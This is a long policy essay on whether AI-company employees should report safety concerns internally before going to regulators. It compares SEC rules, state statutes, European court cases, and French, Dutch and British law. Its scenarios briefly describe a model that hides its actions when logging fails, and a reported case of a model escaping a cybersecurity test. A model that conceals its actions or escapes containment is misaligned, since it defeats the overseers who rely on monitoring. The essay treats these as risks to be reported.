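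One argument for requiring internal reports first is that a single test result rarely shows whether a system is unsafe. Someone on the infrastructure team may know that a second monitor catches what the first one misses, or that the test software broke the logging. An outsider with only the logs might raise a false alarm or fail to see why the logs matter. OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary working discussions, because resolving them "can be a high context endeavor".

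This supports having a conversation before reporting, but the evaluator could have that conversation the next morning. The colleagues with the most context may also have planned the launch, which gives them a reason to interpret an ambiguous result generously. Still, the argument partly applies when the report goes to a regulator bound to secrecy, because that regulator may lack engineers. An agency with good technical staff can ask the company for the context it lacks, but one staffed by two lawyers may not know what to ask.

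### Secrecy and trust

Executives fear that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, and Transformer considers that fear justified. Evidence of a safety problem can also be dangerous in itself. To prove that a model's filter against questions about biological weapons fails, an employee may have to show the prompts that defeat it, and anyone who reads them could use them. To handle this kind of risk, software security researchers customarily tell the vendor about a flaw first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, even if the vendor hasn't repaired it.

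Secrecy is a strong objection to early public disclosure but a much weaker one to reporting to a confidential regulator. California already exempts employee reports under SB 53 from its public records law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, so the evaluator would need legal advice before sending test logs about one. Agencies can also leak information or have it stolen. She could reduce that risk by describing the failure but withholding the prompts that trigger it until the agency offers a secure way to send them.

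The argument from trust is that safety work depends on colleagues admitting in writing that a test was sloppy or that a launch worries them. They may stop doing so if a prosecutor could read their remarks the same day. Requiring the regulator to keep reports secret weakens this argument less than the others, since an engineer whose frank memo ends up in a state file may not be much comforted that the public can't read it.

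However, an internal-first rule only delays that outcome. If the company leaves the fault alone, an employee can still send the memo to the regulator, so the rule protects candour only if companies settle most disagreements themselves. Many employees also follow this order without a rule. A journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers writes in the Transformer article that almost all of them had tried an official channel and failed before they approached the media or legislators. He meets only people who eventually went outside, so his experience can't show how often internal reports succeed. But if he is right that almost all whistleblowers try an official channel first, a rule would change the conduct of few people, some of whom probably had good reasons to skip the internal step.

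### The regulator's workload and the requests to the SEC

An internal step also reduces the number of reports a regulator has to read. If the company fixes a problem, nobody needs to report it, and the remaining reports come with a record of what the employee said and how managers answered. This would help a small agency whether or not it kept reports secret. But the step also removes reports the regulator should see, because some employees drop a concern when their manager frightens them, not only when they get a good answer. It is also unclear whether AI regulators have too many reports to handle, since California won't publish its first figures on them until 2027.

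When the SEC was writing its whistleblower rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, companies and business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wanted it to reward only people who had reported internally first. The Act pays people whose original information leads to a successful enforcement action of more than $1 million. The business groups argued that companies had invested heavily in compliance programmes and that large payments would draw employees away from them. Kohn (2011), in *The SEC's Final Whistleblower Rules Their Impact on Internal Compliance*, wrote that this issue concerned regulated companies most. According to the Federal Register's *Securities Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2011), commenters were "sharply divided", and the SEC did not adopt the requirement.

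Corporate law firms continued to object afterwards. Cadwalader, in *The Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provisions*, called the rules a significant threat to internal compliance because they gave even compliance staff a reason to bypass it. A legal article on Mondaq argued that the rules in effect gave companies 120 days to deal with an internal report, and that this was too short for complex fraud.

These were predictions by firms that advise companies, and they depend heavily on the reward money. An employee who could collect a share of a large penalty has a reason to skip her manager, and perhaps to let the problem grow. SB 53 offers no reward, so this argument hardly applies to the evaluator in San Francisco. It would apply to the incentive programme proposed in New York City if the payments were large. The complaint about time is also weak in her case, because her launch is 14 days away and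 120 days would end more than three months after it.

### De George's conditions and Davis's reply

The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known moral defence of reporting internally first, in work on engineers and the Ford Pinto and in his textbook *Business Ethics* (1982). He thought that an employee may blow the whistle when three conditions hold:

- The firm's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
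- She has reported the threat to her immediate superior and made her moral concern known.
- Her superior has done nothing effective, and she has exhausted the firm's internal procedures, going up to the board of directors if necessary.

De George added two more conditions for whistleblowing to become a duty. The employee must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change.

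Judges defend habeas exhaustion by citing comity between courts, whereas De George's reasons are loyalty and avoiding needless harm. Going public can damage a firm and the people who work there, so an employee should first try less damaging means. This reasoning is persuasive for a call to a newspaper but weaker for a confidential report to an authority, which does the firm much less harm. His third condition is also too slow for the evaluator, who could still be trying to reach the board when the model launches.

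The philosopher Michael Davis criticised this account in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). He argued that De George treats whistleblowers as people who step in to prevent harm, although they rarely prevent any and often suffer greatly for speaking out. Many reveal wrongs that injure nobody physically, or speak after the damage is done. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, testified about it after the shuttle had exploded. Davis based the duty to speak on complicity instead. In his view, a voluntary member of an organisation must reveal what she knows if she justifiably and correctly believes that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks publicly. His conditions do not include exhausting internal procedures.

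Davis's complicity theory still gives the evaluator a reason to report internally. A fault that no manager has noticed is hardly serious wrongdoing by the company, but it may become so if the people in charge learn of it and launch anyway. If they refuse to act, the theory gives her no reason to repeat the warning at every level up to the board while her own test work helps the launch go ahead.

### Four state statutes

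At least four American states have an internal-first rule in their employment law. New York's is in section 740 of its Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). New Jersey's dates from 1986 and is part of the Conscientious Employee Protection Act (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2023, *Written notice required*). Maine's is in *Discrimination against certain employees prohibited* (Maine Legislature). The current text of Ohio's took effect in October 2026 (Ohio Revised Code, 2026, *Reporting violations by state and local officials and employees*). Despite its heading, part of the Ohio law covers anyone who learns of certain violations at work.

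| State | What the employee must do first | How long the employer has | When she may skip the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Make a good-faith effort to bring the matter to a supervisor's attention | A reasonable opportunity to correct it | There is an imminent and serious public danger; she reasonably believes that reporting would lead to concealment or physical harm; the practice could endanger a minor; or she reasonably believes that the supervisor knows and won't correct it |
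| New Jersey | Give a supervisor written notice | A reasonable opportunity to correct it | She is reasonably certain that a supervisor already knows, or she reasonably fears physical harm in an emergency |
| Ohio | Tell a supervisor or other responsible officer orally, then file a detailed written report | 24 hours to correct it or make a reasonable, good-faith effort to do so | The violation is a crime under state laws on air pollution, waste, drinking water or water pollution |
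| Maine | Bring the matter to the attention of someone with supervisory authority | A reasonable opportunity to correct it | She has specific reason to believe that reporting won't lead to prompt correction |

All four statutes work more like procedural default rules than timing rules. If an employee goes to an authority first without an excuse and her employer dismisses her for it, she can't recover the statute's protection by notifying a supervisor afterwards. None has a separate exception for someone too ill to report internally, although New York's "good faith effort" requirement may allow a court to excuse her.

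Maine's exception would probably excuse an employee from reporting internally first if managers had dismissed two similar warnings this year, but the futility rule from habeas cases would not. New Jersey excuses an employee when a supervisor already knows about the problem, even if the supervisor is unlikely to act, but it has no exception for cases where the employer would destroy the evidence.

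Ohio gives the employer the clearest deadline, requiring a written answer within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day, whichever is later. But this procedure covers only a violation that the employer can correct and that the employee reasonably believes is a felony, a crime likely to endanger people, or an improper request for a political contribution. Most faults in an AI model would not qualify. Ohio also requires employees to report internally first when a crime creates an imminent risk of physical harm, whereas in New York an imminent danger can excuse the internal step.

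### The evaluator in Manhattan

Suppose the evaluator works in New York and wants to tell a public authority about the logging. Section 740 covers her only if she reasonably believes that an activity, policy or practice of her employer violates a law, rule or regulation, or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The planned launch is probably a practice, but a model that hides its actions on some tasks may not yet be a specific danger. Her case would be stronger if she could say who might get hurt, such as patients in a hospital network that had agreed to run the model unsupervised on its medication orders.

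On the first day, she emails her manager the test logs, explains the danger to patients and mentions the launch date. New York doesn't require written notice, but the email gives her proof. A message to the company's anonymous line would be riskier, because the statute requires her to notify a supervisor, meaning someone who directs her work or has managerial authority to correct the violation. The email is also a protected disclosure, since section 740 forbids retaliation for reports to a supervisor or a public body.

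She must then give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem, and the statute doesn't say how long that is. If her manager replies that a review will take six weeks, she has a good argument that the opportunity ends before the launch, since a later correction would come too late for the first patients. But a court would decide this only after the company had punished her and she had sued. She could wait until day ten, and a judge could later decide that twelve days would have been reasonable.

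The exceptions might let her act sooner. She could go directly to a public body if her manager had written last month that he knew about the logging and would launch anyway, or if she reasonably believed that he would delete the test results. She could rely less on the exception for danger. On day one the launch is still two weeks away, so a court might not consider the danger imminent, though by day thirteen it probably would. This exception also requires that the danger actually exist, while those for concealment and for a supervisor who won't act require only her reasonable belief. Read literally, it might not protect an evaluator who was honestly and reasonably mistaken about the danger.

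If an exception applies or the reasonable time has passed, she can report to Congress, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or another public body. This part of section 740 would not protect a report to an independent testing laboratory or a newspaper, because neither is a public body.

### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights set out a similar order for reporting in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), a case on freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Prosecutor General's Office dismissed Iacob Guja, who worked in its press department, after he gave a newspaper a letter suggesting that a senior politician had put pressure on prosecutors. The court held that an employee should first go to "the person's superior or other competent authority or body", and to the public only as a last resort, if those routes are clearly impracticable.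 But Guja's office had no procedure for such reports, and the Prosecutor General had known about the letter for six months and shown no sign of acting. The court found that going to a newspaper could be justified and that the dismissal had violated Article 10.

*Guja* ranks a superior and a competent authority equally, and both ahead of the public. It therefore supports a rule against going straight to the press more strongly than a rule against going straight to a regulator.

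In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights applied the same principles to an employment relationship under private law. Brigitte Heinisch, who worked in a Berlin nursing home run by a state-owned company, repeatedly told her superiors between January 2003 and October 2004 that she was overburdened. In November 2004 her lawyer warned management that she might file a criminal complaint. He filed one four weeks later, and the company dismissed her. The court accepted that she owed her employer loyalty and discretion, but it was not convinced that more internal complaints would have led to an investigation or a remedy. It also drew on a German labour court decision that an employee no longer owes this loyalty once her employer has ignored her warning about an unlawful practice. The court found a violation and warned that such dismissals discourage other staff from reporting.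 This weakens the argument that colleagues speak freely when disputes are kept internal.

The judgment in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) confirmed that internal channels have priority in principle but not absolutely. An employee may go outside directly if the internal channel is unreliable or ineffective, if she is likely to face retaliation, or if the information concerns the essence of the employer's business. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC, had given a journalist 14 tax returns and two covering letters showing how multinational companies reduced their taxes. The practices were lawful and part of PwC's normal work, so the judges saw no point in requiring him to ask his superiors to stop them. They accepted that he could go directly to the media and held that his criminal conviction violated Article 10.

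This reasoning treats an AI company's faults differently from its policies. The logging failure is a fault that managers may well want to correct, so the evaluator has no reason under *Halet* to skip reporting to them. If the company had openly decided to sell models without working monitors because monitoring was expensive, an internal report would only tell managers about their own decision.

An employee who fails to report internally, and doesn't explain why, can still lose protection as a whistleblower. In *Article 10 Whistle-blowing* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights' registry cites *Bathellier v. France* and *Stanciulescu v. Romania (no. 2)*, in which employees knew about internal channels but did not use them and gave no convincing explanation. The court did not treat either case as whistleblowing. A "convincing explanation" could be broader than the external cause that American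 habeas law requires, since it might include an employee's illness or an honest misunderstanding of the policy. If an employee goes public without using her employer's internal system, the Council of Europe's 2014 recommendation on whistleblowers, quoted in *Halet*, allows a court to take that into account when it decides on her remedy or level of protection, so she could lose only part of her protection.

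## The case for letting staff choose the channel

When the evaluator emails her manager about the logging, the company learns that she has noticed the fault. This does no harm if the fault is an honest oversight. But if the manager already knew and meant to launch anyway, he now has time to prepare. The test logs are on the company's servers, and he can cut off her access to them in a minute. He could also change the model just enough that her test no longer reproduces the behaviour, and an investigator who arrived a month later would struggle to tell this from a repair. Supporters of free choice want the law to protect her equally whether she goes first to her manager or to a public authority, because she, unlike the legislature, knows her manager.

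An anonymous line may not hide the identity of the person who uses it. If only three people run the long unsupervised tests, a message about those tests has three possible authors, and two of them can truthfully deny writing it.

An internal-first rule also gives the employer more to argue about in court. Suppose the company dismisses the evaluator after she calls the attorney general. Without the rule, the two sides would mostly argue about whether the law protected her report and whether the report was the reason for her dismissal. The rule lets the company also argue that she told the wrong manager, described the fault too vaguely, or didn't wait long enough. She could lose on any of these points even if the model was unsafe and the company dismissed her for saying so. Roger Coleman similarly lost federal review of his death sentence because his lawyers filed a notice three days late.

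Supporters of letting staff choose add that an internal-first rule would mainly constrain the few people who have a reason, good or bad, to avoid reporting internally. An employee might bypass his manager because the manager is implicated, or because he wants leverage in a pay dispute. A legislature can write exceptions for honest employees, but they would then have to predict whether a court will find their fears reasonable. Those who can't may say nothing.

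### Why the SEC refused an internal-first rule

The SEC weighed these arguments when it wrote its reward rules under the Dodd-Frank Act. It received more than 240 comment letters and about 1,300 form letters, and the commissioners adopted the rules by three votes to two on May 25, 2011, according to McDermott's *SEC Whistleblower Rules Encourage but Do Not Require Internal Reporting* (2011). In the release accompanying the rules, the SEC (2011) explained why a person could claim a reward without reporting internally first.

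The commissioners worried most about people staying silent. They believed that a significant number would report to the SEC alone but would tell nobody if they also had to tell their employer. Neither the SEC nor the company would then learn of the violation. Lawyers who represent whistleblowers supported this prediction in their letters. They had seen many such clients, but they also stood to gain from a rule that brought in more of them.

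In some cases, the SEC also wanted to learn of a fraud before the suspects knew that anyone was looking, since they might destroy documents or tamper with witnesses. It pointed out that even a well-run anonymous line can expose the person reporting if only a few people had access to the information. And it thought that companies would build better internal channels if they had to persuade staff to use them, since a company can neglect a mandatory channel with few consequences.

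The tip-off argument is stronger for fraud than for many AI faults. Someone who has falsified accounts nearly always wants to hide it, but a team that has shipped a model with a logging fault may be glad to hear about it. The argument applies to the evaluator mainly if someone has already decided not to fix the fault, or has told the board or the public that it doesn't exist.

The commissioners did want people to use internal channels, and they offered incentives to do so. The SEC pays between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects. Using the company's internal reporting system can raise a person's share, and interfering with that system can lower it. A person who reports internally also gets credit for whatever the company passes on to the SEC, including the results of its own investigation. A tip too weak to earn a reward by itself can therefore earn one if the company's investigators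 develop it into a case.

The other incentive is that an employee who reports to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally keeps the date of the internal report. The proposed rule allowed 90 days. Suppose an accountant tells her compliance office about a fraud on March 1, a colleague reports the same fraud to the SEC on April 1, and she files her own report with the SEC on June 15. The SEC treats her as having come first, provided her information was specific and credible enough to have started an investigation. She can give the company three and a half months without losing her place in line for a reward.

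SB 53 pays no rewards, so California can't copy these incentives directly, but it could copy another SEC practice. In suitable cases, the SEC expected its staff to describe an allegation to the company without revealing who had complained, then wait for the company to investigate and report back. This partly answers the argument that outsiders lack context. An attorney general's office could ask the evaluator's company about the logging on day two and get the same explanation that her manager would have given her. But the office would decide when the company found out, and could first ask the evaluator to save what she had.

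### Digital Realty and the opposite trap

A law can also disadvantage people who report only internally. In 2014 Paul Somers, a vice president at the real estate investment trust Digital Realty, reported several suspected violations of securities law to senior management but not to the SEC. The company dismissed him, as Jackson & Campbell's *Court Reads Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Law Narrowly, Excludes Internal Whistleblower* recounts. He sued for retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, which defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information "to the Commission".

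A federal appeals court ruled for Somers, and both the SEC and the Justice Department argued that Dodd-Frank should cover people who report internally, according to Sidley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Definition of Whistleblower* (2018). The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), holding that the law's protection from retaliation covers only people who report to the SEC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018).

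Somers might have used an older statute, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects both internal and external whistleblowers, as the law firm Jackson Lewis noted. But that act has its own exhaustion rule, which requires a worker to take the complaint through an administrative process before suing. Somers had not done so.

The decision undermined part of what the SEC had set up in 2011. The 120-day period preserves a person's place in line for a reward but doesn't protect her job. If the accountant's employer dismisses her on April 15, while she is still giving it time to act, Dodd-Frank doesn't cover her because she hasn't yet reported to the SEC. The law firm Goodwin concluded in *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) that employees may now skip the internal report and go straight to the SEC.

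Suppose the Manhattan evaluator's company has told investors that its monitors work. If she tells her manager and waits, as New York's section 740 requires, the company could dismiss her before she has any protection under Dodd-Frank. If she writes to the SEC on the same day, Dodd-Frank covers her, but she may lose section 740's protection for that report because she gave the company no time to correct the problem. Other laws may still help her in either case, but no order of reporting preserves all her protections. A lawyer could explain this, but few engineers with a worrying test result would work it out alone. They would not have to if the law protected both routes equally.

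### France and the Netherlands change their rules

France tried an internal-first rule for about five years. Under Sapin II, a 2016 anti-corruption law, an employee had to report first to a superior, the employer or someone the employer had designated. If nobody checked the report within a "reasonable" time, the employee could go to a public authority, a court or a professional body. If that brought no action within three months, the employee could go public. Employees could skip these steps only in cases of grave and imminent danger or a risk of irreversible damage.

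In his committee report, *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des lanceurs d'alerte* (2021), Sylvain Waserman, the member of the National Assembly who sponsored the reform, wrote that while employees waited, the conduct they had reported could continue, important information could disappear, and the employer could begin reprisals. He drew on an evaluation that two other members, Raphaël Gauvain and Olivier Marleix, had published that July. They found that the managers who received reports could have a conflict of interest or be implicated themselves, and that employees knew this and held back. They had also heard from many whistleblowers, in companies and in government, who had suffered serious reprisals that neither their superiors nor the authorities prevented.

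Waserman also complained that an employee who heard nothing back from anyone could not tell whether the law now allowed publication, and that a wrong guess could end in prosecution. Like the SEC, he expected free choice to improve the internal channels, because a company that ignored a report would know that the employee could go elsewhere at once.

Parliament agreed, and the Sénat's February 2022 report on the final text recorded approval for ending the compulsory internal step. The new law protects people whether they report internally or to an authority (*Loi n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022*), but it kept strict conditions on going public.

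This is useful evidence, with two reservations. First, the EU's Whistleblower Directive lets people report directly to an authority, so France had to change its law anyway, and the vote doesn't show what parliament would have done without the directive. Second, Sapin II had an exception for urgent danger but none for cases where a manager was likely to destroy evidence or retaliate. Its failure therefore counts heavily against an internal-first rule with narrow exceptions, but less against one with broad exceptions.

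The Netherlands also dropped the requirement to report internally first, which its 2016 whistleblower law had imposed. The official gazette, the Staatscourant (2021), called this the most important consequence of the new bill. The new law took effect on February 18, 2023. A government brochure, *Bescherming Klokkenluiders* (2023), tells workers that the law now protects them if they go directly to an outside body.

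In its explanatory memorandum, the *Memorie van toelichting* (2021), the Dutch government wrote that internal reporting is generally much better because the people who receive the report can act at once. It noted that member states could say so when advising workers, but that the decision had to stay with the worker. During the debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a Socialist Party member asked the minister to agree that nobody should lose out for having gone to "the wrong door".

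Early results are mixed. Elsenburg, Verheuvel and colleagues reviewed the law's first year for the interior ministry in *Veilig voor de melder* (2025), using about 50 interviews and three surveys. They concluded that direct external reporting clearly helps protect people, partly because it lets them avoid a confrontation with their employer. But a few companies described employees who filed reports during employment disputes, apparently to gain protection. Some reports also went to the wrong authority because the law's definition of wrongdoing is hard to understand. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority had completed only three investigations in each of the previous three years, and some took years.

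The review was a quick early check, and its surveys of workers and employers were not representative, so it can't show how common the tactical reports are. The slow investigations matter more for the evaluator, because the right to go straight to an authority does little for her if the authority opens her file after the launch.

### What advocates want for AI staff

The groups that work on AI whistleblowing mostly want the law to protect both internal and external reports. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, urged the SEC in its comments on the 2011 rules to treat employees equally "whether they choose to make their disclosures internally, externally, or both." It now campaigns for the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers reports to supervisors as well as to authorities. The National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025)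 calls for the same coverage, and for anonymous and confidential reporting within companies.

AIWI takes a similar position. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), by AIWI's founder and two co-authors, praises the pending federal proposals for protecting both internal and external reports. Those proposals now include an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons introduced the amendment in June 2026, with nearly the same protections as Grassley's own bill. AIWI doesn't want free choice to extend to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure only under certain conditions, and never for classified information.

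Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, commented in a personal capacity on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). They objected to a passage that seemed to protect reports of danger only where a company had broken its own policies, since a company could then avoid such reports by adopting weak policies. They did not discuss the order of channels at length, but an internal-first rule could create a similar temptation, because a company has less reason to make its reporting procedure clear if staff lose protection through mistakes in following it.

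### Dangerous details in the wrong inbox

Free choice looks much less attractive when the employee is mistaken or careless. Suppose a colleague of the evaluator believes that the model's filter against questions about biological weapons has stopped working. He has misread his results, and the filter rarely fails. But he has 40 prompts that get through it, and he emails them to a federal agency and two members of Congress. He has raised a false alarm and put prompts that can be used to misuse the model into several ordinary email accounts. If he had told his manager first, the manager could have found the mistake in an hour, and the prompts would have stayed inside the company.

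Current and proposed laws make this more likely by naming so many possible recipients. SB 53 allows reports to any federal authority, and Grassley's bill allows them to any member of Congress. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case of an OpenAI model that escaped from a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, through a previously unknown vulnerability. They argue that an employee who foresaw such a danger should be able to warn the government safely. That seems right, but a warning detailed enough to convince an expert might have included the vulnerability itself.

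An internal step would catch some of these mistakes, and supporters of free choice have to accept losing that safeguard. But it would not keep the prompts secret permanently, because an employee whose manager dismisses his concern can still send them to the same inboxes a month later, angrier and perhaps less careful. The better remedy is to control where the dangerous details go. A legislature could protect employees who send a plain description of the problem to any listed authority, but protect those who hand over prompts, exploits or model weights only if they do so through one secure office.

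Bullock and Arnold proposed something close to this office, a secure government hotline with set procedures for receiving, processing, sharing and acting on reports. They thought companies would benefit too, because the hotline would reduce the risk of leaked trade secrets. To handle the colleague's report well, the hotline would have to work roughly as follows.

The colleague opens an online form with fields for what the model does, how he knows and when the launch is, and a warning not to attach anything that could help an attacker. He can stay anonymous and still answer questions, as people already can with the European AI Office's tool. An engineer employed by the office reads the form the same day, because the Directive's normal time limits would be far too long for a launch in two weeks. If the engineer needs to see the prompts, the colleague uploads a few through an encrypted link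 to a system that only named staff can open.

The engineer then contacts the company, unless there are signs that someone might destroy evidence. She asks about the filter in general terms to avoid identifying the person who complained. The company's answer shows that the filter rarely fails, and the office closes the case or asks for a repair. The colleague keeps his protection because he was honestly mistaken. Someone who knowingly sent a false report would have no protection, which is already the rule under the Directive, according to the Dutch memorandum.

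The office would also need a rule for passing reports on. The SEC may share a whistleblower's identity with other American authorities, which must keep it confidential. Before sharing it with foreign authorities, the SEC decides what assurances to seek. An AI office would need to be at least as careful with the prompts themselves. It would also need to redirect reports that belong elsewhere, as France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, does under the 2022 reform, so that an engineer who picked the wrong agency would not have to start again.

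Such an office would be expensive for a state that might receive only a few dozen serious reports a year, and would have to compete with AI companies for engineers. SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to employ anyone who can read a test log. For now, if the colleague describes the failure but withholds the prompts, the attorney general's staff may have no way to check whether he is right.

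## The case for a time-limited internal step with exceptions

Some people who want AI staff to speak more freely still accept that staff should first raise a concern through an official channel, if the channel is good and the wait is short. Their position depends on details that both other sides can leave vague, such as when the wait begins and what happens to someone who doesn't wait.

### The Right to Warn letter

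On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six withheld their names. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The letter followed news that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

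The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They thought ordinary whistleblower law too weak because it concentrates on illegal activity, and many AI risks break no law. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by holding back vested pay.
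2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

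The letter's fourth principle contains a conditional exhaustion rule. The signatories "accept that concerns should be raised through such a process initially" once an adequate anonymous process exists, but they want staff to remain free to go to the public until then. The habeas statute similarly excuses a prisoner from exhausting state remedies when the state has no process that could hear his claim.

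However, the process in the letter leads to regulators and an independent organisation as well as the board. If the evaluator used it on the day she repeated her test, she could tell a regulator that same day, and only the public would have to wait. The letter therefore does not support telling the company before a regulator.

In response, OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned the company's Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline opened about two months earlier. The line falls short of what the signatories wanted because, under the current policy, OpenAI reviews reports internally and doesn't promise to send them to a regulator or an outside expert. The anonymous process that SB 53 requires also takes reports no further than the company's own officers and directors. By the letter's standard, staff at these companies may still go public first, although the letter isn't binding and would not protect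 them in court.

The letter also leaves out who decides whether a process is adequate and how long an employee must wait before it has "failed". An employee and her company would probably disagree about both.

### The SEC's 120-day wait

When the SEC wrote its reward rules in 2011, it let most employees choose where to report but made some people wait. *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), now applies the wait to officers and directors who hear of misconduct from someone else or through the company's compliance processes, and to employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit. It also covers outside firms that do this work or investigate possible violations, and accountants on certain engagements that securities law requires. An officer who personally discovers that other executives are breaking the law doesn't have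 to wait.

In its Federal Register release, the SEC explained that it didn't want such people "front running" internal investigations, which means racing the company to the regulator for a personal reward. The rule therefore doesn't count what they learn in these roles as their own "independent knowledge", which they need for an award. It makes an exception in three situations:

- The person has a reasonable basis to believe that telling the SEC is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial injury to the finances or property of the company or its investors.
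- The person has a reasonable basis to believe that the company is acting in a way that will impede an investigation.
- At least 120 days have passed since the person told the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or a supervisor.

Suppose an internal auditor finds false invoices on March 1 and tells the chief legal officer on March 11. She can qualify for an award from July 9. If she had told no one, the waiting period would not have started unless the circumstances showed that one of those senior people already knew, in which case it would have started when she received the information.

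The exception for substantial injury is narrow. The SEC expects that most people who use it will have to show that managers knew of an imminent violation and were not taking steps to prevent it. The exception also covers only financial and property losses, so a danger to hospital patients would not count unless it threatened investors too. To cover such dangers, an AI rule would have to mention physical harm.

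The exception for obstruction is broader than its habeas equivalent. A prisoner must show that officials kept him from using the state remedy, but the auditor needs only a reasonable basis to believe that the company is, for example, destroying documents or improperly influencing witnesses, even if nobody has stopped her from reporting.

Under the 120-day rule, a compliance officer who writes to the SEC on the first day risks losing only an award and keeps her legal protection from retaliation. The rule is therefore much milder than New York's notice rule.

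The evaluator's job resembles internal audit, so a rule modelled on the SEC's would make her wait while letting an engineer from another team report at once. SB 53 does nearly the opposite. It gives special protection to staff who assess catastrophic risks and lets them go straight to the attorney general. Whistleblower groups told the SEC that its exclusions would shut out many of the people best placed to know about misconduct. That objection is stronger for AI, because few people outside the testing teams may understand a fault well enough to report it.

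### The British tiers

British law doesn't set a waiting period, but it requires more of a worker as the audience for her disclosure widens. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, she must always reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of the listed wrongs. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations and dangers to anyone's health or safety, so a danger can qualify even if it breaks no law.

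| Who receives the disclosure | What else the worker needs |
|---|---|
| Her employer, or a lawyer she asks for advice | Nothing more |
| A "prescribed person", usually a regulator that ministers have listed for that subject | A reasonable belief that the subject falls within the regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true |
| Anyone else, such as a newspaper | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true; no motive of personal gain; a disclosure that is reasonable in all the circumstances; and either an earlier report to her employer or the regulator, a reasonable belief that such a report would bring retaliation, or, where no regulator covers the subject, a reasonable belief that telling her employer would probably lead to concealed or destroyed evidence |
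| Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious | The same belief, motive and reasonableness, but no earlier report or fear of retaliation or concealment |

If the evaluator worked in London, she could go straight to a prescribed regulator without telling her manager, but only if ministers had listed one for faults in AI models. If no regulator's remit covered her finding, every outside recipient except her lawyer would fall into the "anyone else" rows. She would then have to report internally first unless she feared retaliation or concealment, or could show that the failure was exceptionally serious. A gap in the list of regulators can therefore create something close to an internal-first rule.

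The Act can also cover reports to independent testing laboratories. When an employer's procedure authorises workers to report to an outsider, the law treats that report as one made to the employer. If an AI company named a laboratory in its policy, British staff who followed the procedure could report to it under the Act's easiest conditions for protection.

A worker who makes a mistake in the company's procedure doesn't automatically lose protection. If she reported internally and then went to a newspaper, the tribunal would consider whether she had followed the procedure, how serious the reported failure was, whether she breached any confidence owed to other people, and what the employer did or might reasonably have done about her report. This is more lenient than procedural default, but she can't know in advance how a tribunal will weigh those factors.

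### Choices for a legislature

A legislature that wanted a time-limited step for AI would first have to decide when the time limit starts. If it started when the company acknowledged the report, the company could delay it by staying silent. The EU's Whistleblower Directive deals with this by starting the feedback period seven days after the report if no acknowledgement has arrived. It would be simpler to start the time limit when the employee sends the report, a date she can prove.

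The number of internal levels affects the length of the wait more than any single deadline. A habeas prisoner must complete one full round of state appeals, but the SEC accepts a report to any one of the people on its list. If an AI rule gave five days each to the evaluator's manager, the compliance team, senior leadership and a board committee, the evaluator would finish on day 20, six days after the launch.

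The wait should also end when it no longer serves a purpose. The SEC's exceptions don't mention a refusal to act. If the chief legal officer tells the auditor on day three that the company will do nothing, the auditor must still wait until day 120 unless the refusal suggests substantial injury or obstruction. An AI rule could end the wait at once if the company refused to act, announced an earlier launch or retaliated. It would also need an incapacity exception, which the SEC's rule lacks.

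An employee who skips the internal step can lose an award, under the SEC's rule, or all protection, under New York's. A legislature could instead make delay the only consequence. The authority would keep an early report, tell the employee to notify the company, and open an investigation when the internal period ended. The employee would be protected throughout. This would give the company time to respond without putting the employee's job at risk over a procedural mistake.

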